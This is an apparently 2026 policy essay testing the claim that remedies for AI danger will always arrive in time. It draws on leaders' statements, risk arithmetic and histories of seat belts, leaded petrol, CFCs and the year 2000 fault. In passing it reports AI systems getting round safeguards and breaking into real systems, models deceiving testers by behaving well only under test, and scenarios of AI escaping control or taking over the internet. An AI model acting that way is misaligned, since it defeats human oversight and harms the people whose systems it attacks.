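The Future of Life Institute replied to the September call in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). Mark Brakel, its policy director, called the proposal for an international institution and the companies' offer of on-site inspectors "excellent first steps, but we need more". He wanted governments to press companies immediately to limit *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI, until researchers have made it safe. He also asked for investment in hardware that could verify what computer chips are doing, so that China and the United States could one day check each other's compliance with a deal, and he warned governments against shielding AI companies from liability.

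The institute's head had made blunter demands four days earlier. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) wanted every country to require a licence before a company develops or releases a system, and to make executives criminally liable for significant harm. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and a market ban for companies that fail basic safety requirements. The September call includes none of these measures. Its signatories ask others to act, but only ask them to consider action on the institution.

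Brakel overstates the novelty when he writes that heads of state are recognising "for the first time" that companies can't manage the risks alone. Biden's 2023 order and Sunak's institute were both based on that idea. But this history strengthens the complaint from Brakel's institute, because leaders had been saying for three years that companies should not police themselves, and in 2026 they were still calling for mandatory tests.

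Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, defended the call in a radio interview on the day it came out. Asked what a call changes, he more or less accepted the interviewer's doubt, but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries do the most advanced research. Støre's government can't order a halt in California, but it can try to build a common position broad enough that the Americans and the Chinese would find it awkward to stay outside.

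The range of countries that signed is also valuable. The 20 include Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye and the Emirates as well as the European governments that usually sign such documents, so it's hard to dismiss this one as a European scheme to regulate American companies. Some of the 20 would probably not have signed if it had called for criminal liability for executives or an immediate halt to self-improvement. Governments can also start on standards and incident reports while they disagree about the rest.

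The Paris text is some evidence of how this approach works in practice. Three of the missing powers and several of the companies signed it, and it includes a concrete shutdown promise that the September call lacked. But the diplomats gave up the call's two strongest ideas. They replaced "mandatory pre-deployment testing" with support for evaluation where appropriate, and dropped the international institution. Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the September call were not on the Paris list of 10 November.

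Whether that was a good trade depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive. If they are ten years away, a weak text that more countries sign each year could become a strong one, as many treaties have. If Dario Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover within a year is right, the process is much too slow. The institute has the stronger argument on one point, because Aguirre's last demand does not depend on the United States or China. The European Union, Canada, Australia and the other signatories have large markets and could refuse to admit models that had not passed a test, though they did not threaten this in the call.

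### China, India and Africa

Chinese leaders' statements about AI don't easily explain China's absence from both lists. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The initiative also supports United Nations discussions about an international institution to govern AI, which is close to the September call's third demand. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems to keep it safe, reliable and controllable. That July his premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.

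Chinese leaders differ in what else they want from such a body. The 2023 initiative says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups. Li warned that AI could become a game for a few countries and companies. These are fairly clear references to American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Beijing may be reluctant to join a control scheme drafted by European governments if it suspects the scheme would also limit China's access to the technology. That is a guess about motives, but it fits the official texts better than the idea that Xi sees no danger.

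India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has come closest to Trump's answer. He and Macron chaired an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In his opening speech, Modi said that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans hold the key to our shared future. On jobs, he said history had shown that technology changes work but does not make it disappear. Trump drew on past technologies in the same way when he cited television and radio. But Modi also asked for common rules to address risks and build trust. In a joint declaration reported by The Tribune, he and Macron committed their countries to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.

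Modi's main concern at that summit was access. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that he stressed the challenge of not leaving the global South behind, including India's 1.4 billion people. The summit's final statement, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, has the same priorities. It lists safety among the questions for "global reflection", alongside sustainable development, innovation and respect for international law, and covers jobs and energy at more length.

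Presidents William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed the September call, in which the leaders ask for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits". Their request for expertise and trusted evaluation in every region would particularly help African governments, because a ministry in Nairobi that wants to know whether a model is safe must now rely on its developer or a foreign testing institute. Sierra Leone, led by President Julius Maada Bio, later joined the Paris text. No Latin American leader was on either list.

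### Does control exist, or does somebody have to build it?

Trump told GB News that there will always be something to stop the machines, treating a future remedy as certain. The other leaders differ from him and from each other on whether people control AI now and what it would take to keep that control.

| Statement | How the speakers treat human control of AI |
|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | People have it, as long as somebody stands near the cord |
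| Sunak, October 2023 | People have it and will probably keep it, but governments must learn to test for the danger |
| Xi, 2023 and 2025 | Developers and the state must build it |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | People have it over nuclear decisions and must not give it up |
| Modi, February 2025 | People have it and will go on having it |
| September call, 2026 | People have it, but incidents show it slipping, and it needs new rules and institutions |
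| Paris call, November 2026 | Companies promise to build shutdown mechanisms for what they run themselves |
| Burnham, November 2026 | People have it but could soon lose it |

Some of these are judgement calls, because the usual wording is ambiguous. The September signatories write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and Burnham also says "remain", which suggests that people are in control today. Yet the same signatories describe AI systems that got round their safeguards and broke into real systems, so people were not in control of some models at some times. In his own statement that day, Støre said more directly that leaders had to get better control of the most advanced models, and that development had to go at a pace that allowed it.

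Stubb described a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing down, and he preferred cooperating. Many leaders try to do more than one of these at once. At the Paris summit of 2025, Macron called for rules and a "framework of trust" while announcing €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Union announced a €200 billion plan to improve its position in the race. At the same meeting, Vice President Vance warned against "excessive regulation", and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, citing the national interest. A leader who mainly sees a race has a reason to put off any control that might delay development by a few months.

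For leaders who talk about access, control is often about which countries will control the technology and whether anybody could cut them off from it. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic take its newest models offline over a possible security problem. SecurityWeek reports that the dispute between the White House and the company fuelled European distrust of American dominance. The shutdown showed that a government could have a frontier model switched off within days, which was reassuring for anyone worried about runaway AI. It also showed European customers that a foreign government could switch off a service they relied on without asking them.

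## What must be true for the argument to hold?

The June shutdown of Anthropic's models worked because officials noticed a possible problem and had power over the company, the company could take the models offline quickly, and nobody else had to cooperate. The argument that there will always be a way to stop dangerous systems holds only if the same conditions are met for every serious danger from AI, including dangers nobody has encountered yet.

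### The five premises

The argument depends on five premises:

1. Somebody will notice the problem.
2. The people with the power to do something about it will act.
3. A remedy exists, or people can build one.
4. Everyone who matters will apply it.
5. All of this will happen before the harm becomes irreversible.

On GB News, Trump asserted only that a remedy will exist.

People can fail to notice a problem because it is hidden, as it would be if a dangerous AI system behaved well whenever somebody tested it. They can also see the evidence but disagree about what it means, which has much the same practical effect.

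People with power may notice the danger and still do nothing. Acting costs money and loses votes now, the benefit comes later if at all, and a rival may gain from the delay. They may also distrust whoever is giving the warning, as Trump distrusts Dario Amodei.

Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee a remedy. Doctors knew about tuberculosis for thousands of years before they had a drug that cured it. Similarly, Evan Hubinger complains that researchers have no plan for aligning superintelligence.

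The number of people who have to apply a remedy depends on the danger. A seat belt protects whoever wears it, so a country gets most of the benefit if nine drivers in ten buckle up. But if one runaway AI system could do irreversible harm, it would not be enough for nine in ten AI companies to be careful.

The last premise can fail even if the other four are true. A society could notice the danger, agree to act, find a remedy that works and get everyone to use it, but finish a year too late.

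### The timing condition

The last premise can be written as an inequality, with every time counted from the moment the danger begins to develop:

**time to notice + time to agree + time to build and deploy < time to irreversible harm**

The *response lag* is the time between the first good evidence of a harm and a remedy that works at scale. It consists of the time to agree on a remedy and the time to build and deploy it.

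Suppose a country starts lining its water pipes with a new plastic, which leaks a poison that will permanently ruin the groundwater after thirty years. Doctors notice an odd pattern of illness after three years. Parliament argues for four years before banning the lining, and engineers spend another three replacing the pipes. The whole process takes ten years, so the country saves its groundwater with twenty years to spare. Some people fall ill in the meantime, but this is consistent with the argument, whose conclusion is only that the remedy will come before the harm is irreversible.

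Now suppose that the poison ruins the groundwater in two years. The country has the same doctors, parliament and engineers, but it fails completely because the damage is done a year before anybody notices. Holding the parliamentary vote in a single afternoon would not have helped. Even if every stage took half as long, the country would still need five years.

A society's record of fixing problems is weak evidence that it can stop the next one until somebody compares the speed of its response with the speed of the harm. A country that took ten years to deal with each of twenty slow poisons would have an excellent record but no protection against a poison that acted quickly.

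The stages can overlap, which saves time, as when engineers start designing new pipes while parliament is still arguing. A society can also do most of the building before the danger begins, for example by putting a shutdown mechanism into every AI system. But somebody has to pay for that preparation before there is a visible problem, and a person who trusts that remedies will always turn up has less reason to pay.

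Nobody knows the right-hand side of the inequality for AI, the time until irreversible harm. In Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover, it is six to twelve months. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in an August 2026 essay, circulated in abridged form as *Guest essay*, that building an adequate domestic and international framework for AI "will take years". If both are right and such a takeover could not be undone, the condition fails. If irreversible harm is thirty years away, Gates's framework would probably be ready in time.

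### How likely are all five together?

Suppose that each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true and that they are independent, so whether one holds doesn't affect the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, a person would have to be about 98% sure of each premise, though it is easy to assume that being 90% sure of each is enough.

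The other 41% is the chance that the response fails if AI does become dangerous in this way, not the overall chance of catastrophe. Somebody who thought there was only a 10% chance of AI becoming dangerous in this way would put the overall risk at about 4%. That is far from certain doom, but still too high to support the claim that "It's going to be fine."

A defender can fairly object that the premises are not independent. A society that notices a terrible danger is frightened, and frightened people agree faster, spend more on finding a remedy and put more pressure on anyone who holds out. If the chance of noticing is 90%, and each later step is 98% likely once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that every step succeeds is about 83%.

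If each of the argument's five premises is individually 90% likely, the chance that all five hold is between 50% and 90%. It reaches 90% only if, whenever one premise fails, they all fail. Some premises also make others less likely. For example, bringing every country into an agreement takes years of negotiation, so the remedy is less likely to arrive in time.

The defender's better reply is that societies can try again after a failure. If a response has a 59% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 93%, provided the attempts are independent. Most everyday safety has developed in roughly this way. But a second try is possible only if the first failure leaves somebody able to make it. When the harm is irreversible, each new danger lowers the chance of avoiding it altogether. A society that faces three such dangers, with a 59% chance of stopping each,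 has about a 21% chance of stopping all three.

### Learning from mistakes

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made the fullest case for relying on second chances in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, quotes his opening contrast between "trial and error" and "trial without error". Trial without error means allowing nothing new until somebody has shown it is safe. Wildavsky associated it with *anticipation*, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. He thought the better strategy was usually *resilience*, which the publisher's summary of the book describes as learning from error how to bounce back in better shape.

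His reasons were practical. Most improvements in medicine, public health and product design came from trial and error, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky*. A ban on a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may push people towards a less well understood substitute. Precaution also costs money, and richer people can afford better food, safer neighbourhoods and more visits to the doctor. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, which is sympathetic to him, concludes that an expensive safety rule can therefore kill more people than it saves.

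Wildavsky's view is a much better basis for Trump's optimism than television and radio. He holds that a government needs wealth, knowledge and institutions that can change course. These help with almost any danger, so the government doesn't have to guess which AI danger will arise.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard objection in his 2002 paper "Existential Risks". He argued that trial and error cannot be the approach to a danger that might end humanity, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Wildavsky had already conceded something close to this in his book, where he allowed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years before the book, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if conditions were so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe, "we would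 need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Both sides therefore agree that trial and error is the wrong approach when an error could be unrecoverable, but they disagree about whether advanced AI is such a case.

Defenders reply that smaller failures usually come before the final error, and that people learn from them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake before anyone lets it make important decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

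Trial and error works well for a system that is merely clumsy. It works less well for one that behaves well during tests and changes once it has more power, because such a system passes every early trial. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can look inside the system and use other AI to help detect deception. These are real advantages, but whether they are large enough is one of the main disagreements between the two camps, and Wildavsky's theory can't settle it.

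Some people doubt Bostrom's worry more generally. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* treats civilisation as a complex system that could easily stop working. In the online discussion of the paper, one participant replies that mosquitoes are complex systems too, so by the same logic they should be really easy to wipe out. People rebuild and adapt, and killing all of them would be hard. But permanent loss of control could happen with most of humanity still alive.

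### Do people sleepwalk into disasters?

The researcher Stefan Schubert has a different reason for optimism. He thinks people who predict disaster tend to forget that others will react, an error he calls *sleepwalk bias* in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a bloody revolution, and before 2000 people predicted that a date fault would bring down the world's computers. Schubert thinks most such cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

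He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interfere with it. People also confuse predictions, which are what they would bet on, with warnings, which are what they expect unless somebody acts. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years could be either. If Hubinger assumed that governments and companies would carry on much as they do now, his estimate is a warning, and the probability he should bet on is lower.

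About eight days of diplomacy might have been enough to avert many wars, but Schubert's readers could point to the First World War, which followed a crisis of more than a month, and the *Titanic*, which took over two and a half hours to sink with places still empty in the lifeboats. Schubert replied that people do sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than is commonly thought. Another reader pointed out that nobody had collected a representative sample of warnings to check.

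After that exchange he added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- the catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react
- it is unclear whether it will happen, or hard to observe
- it is not vivid enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns
- conflict gets in the way, or each party hopes that others will bear the cost
- the problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought

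These conditions resemble the ways the five premises can fail. Schubert himself gave artificial general intelligence, AI with broad human-like abilities, as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. The rivalry between the United States and China fits the condition about conflict, and Amodei's forecast, if it is right, fits the one about speed. So sleepwalk bias is a reason to discount predictions of disaster in general, but the discount may well need to be small for AI.

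Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the first problem is recognizing the danger. His 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", describes an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to react, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that no such signal would come for AI, and that people would go on disagreeing about the evidence until it was too late.

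One could reply that many people did react in 2026. The leaders who signed the September call cited actual incidents, and several heads of AI companies asked for a slower pace. The alarm also doesn't have to convince everyone, only the few governments and companies that could act.

Yet the same break-in at Hugging Face that alarmed Norway's prime minister did not stop Trump from calling the danger a hoax two months later. Gates has given further evidence for Yudkowsky's view. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he told *The New York Times* that the industry had ignored milestones it once said would call for more caution, such as AI escaping its creators' control. If he is right, people can agree on an alarm in advance and still ignore it when it goes off. Gates also said that executives who are very worried in private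 tell each other not to admit it, because doing so would make it harder to raise money. Their behavior is fairly close to that of the people in the room with the smoke, except that the executives who look calm are themselves worried.

### Does slow adoption buy enough time?

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the timing condition most directly, because they think its right-hand side is long. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building products that use it, and both from people and organisations changing their habits enough for the products to matter. Invention can be quick while the other two stages take decades. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power still hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to rearrange whole buildings and retrain workers before they gained much from it.

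Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from its use, so slow adoption would give society time to respond.

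They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intent on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and more research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. They would rather not respond to such a risk by restricting who can build AI, because that would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if those companies failed.

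David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem with waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and households depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. This links the stages on the left side of the timing condition, because the longer people take to notice the harms, the longer they will need to deploy the remedy.

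Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this without naming Collingridge. They agree that it is hard to establish AI's risks before people use it, and that regulators could be too late if people adopted it very quickly. They also admit that regulators have been slow with social media, where it is difficult to prove that a product caused a harm. Like Wildavsky, they recommend resilience, but they want governments to prepare for it with early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for computer networks. Collingridge similarly advised societies to prefer technologies that they could still correct cheaply after finding a mistake.

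A dangerous system may be able to do harm before anyone adopts it. No hospital or factory had reorganised itself around the models that broke into Hugging Face. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that human attackers can do harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. They say that their argument about slow diffusion applied to jobs, and that their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, makes a similar distinction, granting that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market.

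Kapoor and Narayanan have a reasonable precedent for their view of attack and defence. Automated tools have for years found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but they became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that for a brief period teenagers could bring down major websites. They also think that rivals can match the best models within months, so restricting access gains little time.

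Narayanan and Kapoor's assessment of governments is more awkward for the remedy argument. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the original paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, sum up the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." In the follow-up, he and Kapoor call the record on resilience underwhelming and say Washington has taken no concrete action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They blame decades of accumulating vetoes and procedure. They still think resilience is the right policy, but the remedy argument depends on governments carrying it out.

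### "We have done it before"

In *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (2023), Gates put the remedy argument more clearly than any head of government has. He wrote that the best reason to think people could manage the risks "is that we have done it before". After the first car crash, for example, people responded with speed limits, safety standards, licences and drink-driving laws rather than a ban. He also thought that AI would help to solve problems that AI caused, such as by detecting faked videos.

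He said he was not dealing with AI that could learn any subject or task, and he left open what would happen if a "super AI" set its own goals. So he expressly left out the danger Bev Turner asked Trump about.

By August 2026 Gates had changed his mind about the analogy. Comparisons with past innovations "are misleading", he wrote in the abridged essay, because nobody has experience of a technology that people can adopt so quickly or that can think like a human. Earlier transitions took generations and created new work that needed human thought, which AI can now replace. In an interview reported in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he said that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". He also said that the bad effects "other than robots" were imminent. Robots were the one danger that Trump had pictured.

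Gates wants new national institutions and an international one that borrows from nuclear inspections and aviation rules, but he no longer expects them to appear without a great effort. He also doubts that anyone will find a credible way to slow AI down globally. One man's change of heart does not alter the historical record, but Gates gave reasons why that record may not apply to AI, and a defender of the argument would have to answer them.

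The record itself is also a problem, because nobody can look back on a danger that killed everyone. People will always find that humanity has survived every threat so far. A thousand civilisations might each face ten dangers, any of which is fatal if the response fails. About 904 survive if each response works 99% of the time, and about 349 if each works 90% of the time. Historians in every surviving civilisation find the same record of ten successful responses out of ten, so they can't tell from it how reliable those responses were.

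Some philosophers think this goes too far. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives after a whole firing squad shoots at him. If they had hit him, he would not be alive to wonder why, but he is surely right to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, survival is some evidence that the world is fairly safe. In the example, survival is about 2.6 times as likely in the safer world, so it should shift a person's opinion somewhat but not settle the matter.

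Defenders can also point out that most of the technologies in the record, such as cars and kitchen appliances, could never have killed everyone. People would have been around to record the failures as well as the successes, so the successes are real evidence. However, they are evidence about dangers that allow a second try, which dangerous AI systems may not.

### When reassurance weakens the response

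Every remedy in the record exists because somebody was alarmed enough to demand it, pay for it or build it. So anyone who cites those remedies as a reason to stay calm is arguing against the alarm that produced them. Schubert saw this problem with his own idea. If pessimistic predictions can defeat themselves by prompting people to act, he wrote, "so may optimistic predictions", and he thought it would be dangerous to cut back on efforts against existential risk because of sleepwalk bias.

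A related essay, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, argues that forecasting such a risk can change it. Suppose a respected adviser tells a government that the risk of some disaster is 2%. The government relaxes, and because it does so little, the risk is really 20%. If the adviser says 30% instead, the government works hard and brings the risk down to 3%. Both forecasts are wrong, but the second leaves the country far safer. The essay recommends conditional predictions. The adviser could say that the risk is 20% if the government does nothing and 3% if it acts, which would be accurate in either case and would show ministers how much they could reduce the risk by acting.

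Defenders can fairly reply that not everybody has to be alarmed. Airline passengers can relax because engineers and inspectors worry on their behalf, and a panicking public may demand bad rules. People can also use the remedy argument without encouraging anyone to relax, as Gates did in 2023. He followed his optimism with "But we need to move fast" and asked for new laws and more expertise in government, citing past successes as a reason to think the work would succeed.

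Trump's advice to "think more positively" might be harmless from someone with no responsibility for safety, but a president is closer to the person whose job is to check for danger. The argument assumes that those with power will act, which is partly a prediction about Trump himself. The more he trusts that somebody will find a way to stop dangerous machines, the less likely he is to act.

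## Do everyday technologies show that remedies arrive in time?

The one piece of evidence Trump gave GB News that AI would be fine was that television had not put the movies out of business. In Roll Call's transcript, he then seems to begin stating a general rule, "and it's always", but breaks off. If there is such a rule, the history of everyday technologies should show it.

### Television and the cinema

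The prediction about the movies was closer to the truth than Trump suggested. British cinemas sold 1.6 billion tickets in 1946, about 33 for every person in the country. Between 1955 and 1970, the share of households with a television rose from a third to over nine in ten, and cinema admissions fell by 85%, according to UK Parliament's *Video killed the cinema's star*. Admissions reached their lowest point, 54 million, in 1984, after video recorders had arrived. Multiplexes helped bring some of the audience back, but the BFI, Britain's film institute, counted 123.5 million admissions in 2025, about 92% below the peak.

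Pautz (2002), in *The Decline in Average Weekly Cinema Attendance, 1930-2000*, estimates that weekly cinema attendance also fell in the United States, from 65% of the population in 1930 to under 10% in 2000. Of the factors Pautz tested, the number of homes with a television had the strongest statistical link to the decline. But television was not the only cause. Attendance began to fall in the late 1940s, before most homes had a set, as families moved to suburbs far from the city cinemas.

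The film business survived by selling its work in other ways. By 2000 the Hollywood studios were earning more from home video than from cinemas, and film-makers spent a record £2.8 billion in Britain in 2025. So Trump is right that the movies are still in business, although most of the cinema audience switched to watching at home.

The worst threat from television was lost trade. Cinema owners and their staff suffered, but people stayed in because they liked watching it. To find out whether remedies arrive in time, we have to look at technologies that hurt people.

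### Four dangers and their remedies

The table covers three technologies that did physical harm, and the year 2000 computer fault, which threatened to do so. People often cite all four as problems that society solved. The response lag can vary by decades depending on which dates one picks, so some rows give more than one lag.

| Danger | First good evidence | Binding remedy | Harm in between | Could anyone undo it? |
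|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crashes without seat belts (United States) | 1930s, from doctors; 1942, from crash research | 1968, belts in all new cars; from 1984, state laws on wearing them | About a million road deaths from 1942 to 1968, some of which belts would have prevented | No, but later drivers were safer |
| Leaded petrol | 1924 | 1996, US ban for road vehicles; 2021, last country stops selling it | Heart disease, strokes and damage to children's brains | Mostly not, but new exposure fell |
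| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1987 Montreal Protocol, in force from 1989 | A hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring, and more skin cancer | The layer is recovering; the cancers are permanent harm |
| Year 2000 computer fault | 1971 in print; 1993 for a wide audience | No worldwide rule, but a fixed deadline | Scattered failures, and repairs costing perhaps $300 billion or more | Mostly |

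### Seat belts

Cars, which Bill Gates chose as his example in 2023, do support the remedy argument, but the remedy took a long time.

Edward Claghorn patented a seat belt in 1885, but carmakers took little notice until the 1930s. According to *Motor Vehicle Safety*, Claire Straith, a plastic surgeon in Detroit, was then seeing more and more facial injuries from crashes and pressed carmakers to act. Hugh DeHaven provided the science. According to *Safety in accidents*, he had nearly died in 1917 while trying to become a military pilot, and he believed that better engineering would have prevented his worst injuries. In 1942 he published a paper showing that people can survive falls of 50 to 150 feet, which implies that car designers can do a great deal to protect the people inside.

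American carmakers and officials therefore had the remedy for decades before anyone required it. Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, describes why they did so little. The industry supported better roads and better drivers, but thought safety did not sell, especially after Ford advertised a model's safety features in 1956 and few people bought it. The federal government was unwilling to tell private companies what to do.

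A scandal helped change this. General Motors had hired private detectives to find material to discredit Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had written a book about unsafe cars. When a Senate aide heard that two men had followed Nader into a Senate building, he told his chairman he thought the incident had secured a strong safety bill. The Senate approved the vehicle bill 76 to 0 in June 1966. When President Johnson signed it that September, he said that nearly three times as many Americans had died in traffic accidents that century as in all the country's wars.

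In 1981, thirteen years after belts became compulsory in new cars, only about 11% of Americans wore them. Use began to rise when states passed laws on wearing them, starting with New York in 1984, and it reached 68% in 1997, according to *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a history by the CDC, the American public health agency. That was 55 years after DeHaven's paper. Belts were not yet a remedy that worked at scale while about nine in ten people left them unfastened, so the 1968 rule is too early an endpoint. A defender who used it anyway, and counted from 1960, when studies were finding that belts prevent deaths, as *Seatbelts and road traffic collision injuries* notes, would get a lag of only eight years.

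*Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* estimates that laws requiring people to wear seat belts save 10,000 American lives a year. If the laws would have saved a similar number earlier, each decade of delay led to about 100,000 avoidable deaths.

Still, American road deaths fell from 18 per 100 million miles travelled in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997, according to the CDC. More than half of that fall came before the 1966 law, so people were making driving safer long before the federal government required it. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimates that belts, air bags and other equipment saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. This is trial and error as Wildavsky described it, and it could work because each crash killed a few people at most and left everyone else free to learn from it.

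### Leaded petrol

In 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead made engines perform better, according to the radio station Michigan Public (2021). Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died from exposure to the additive they were making. NDTV's *Leaded Petrol Use Eradicated Globally, Will Prevent 1.2 Million Premature Deaths* (2021) dates the first public concern to that year.

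Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. Collingridge described the same problem in 1980. A committee appointed by the US surgeon general reported in 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban. It asked for more research, but the government left most of that to the industry.

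By the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a statement from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), links the fuel to heart disease, stroke and cancer, and cites studies suggesting that it lowered children's IQ by 5 to 10 points. The United States began reducing the lead in its petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. But 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, when UNEP began its campaign against it, and Algeria did not use up its stock until July 2021.

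The response lag was therefore 72 years for the American ban and 97 for the world. UNEP estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. An optimist can fairly call that a triumph, but the figure is also a rough estimate of the premature deaths caused by each of the last years of delay.

### Why the ozone layer did better

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind the lead additive, later helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs don't burn and aren't very poisonous, so they replaced more dangerous gases and looked like a safety improvement.

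In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirteen years after the first warning and before scientists had fully settled what was causing the loss.

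The effort to limit CFCs had several advantages. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all of them, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont had fought regulation for years, but in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes, it backed international limits. Substitutes also meant that nobody had to give up refrigerators. Scientists could measure the ozone every year, which made the damage hard to dispute and would later show whether the treaty was working.

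The first version of the treaty was fairly weak, since it only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments tightened it to a full phase-out within a few years, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. This is about the best precedent for Norway's hope that a modest call on AI could grow into something stronger. Even so, the United Nations' scientific assessment of 2022 projected that the ozone over Antarctica would not return to its 1980 level until about 2066, 92 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

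Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If the industry had happened to use bromine instead of chlorine in its products, he thought, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the problem. The same scientists and governments, though just as competent, would have been too late to prevent it.

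### Was the year 2000 fault a false alarm?

Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would treat the year as 1900. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about this in print in 1971. Few managers paid attention until the 1990s, and interest grew particularly after Peter de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000" appeared in the trade newspaper *Computerworld* in 1993. Companies and governments then spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Midnight passed with no disaster, and many people concluded there had never been a serious problem.

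The work to repair the year 2000 bug suggests otherwise. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its Michigan assembly plants in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. That same year, a Michigan greengrocer sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Repairers also missed some faults. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until May 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

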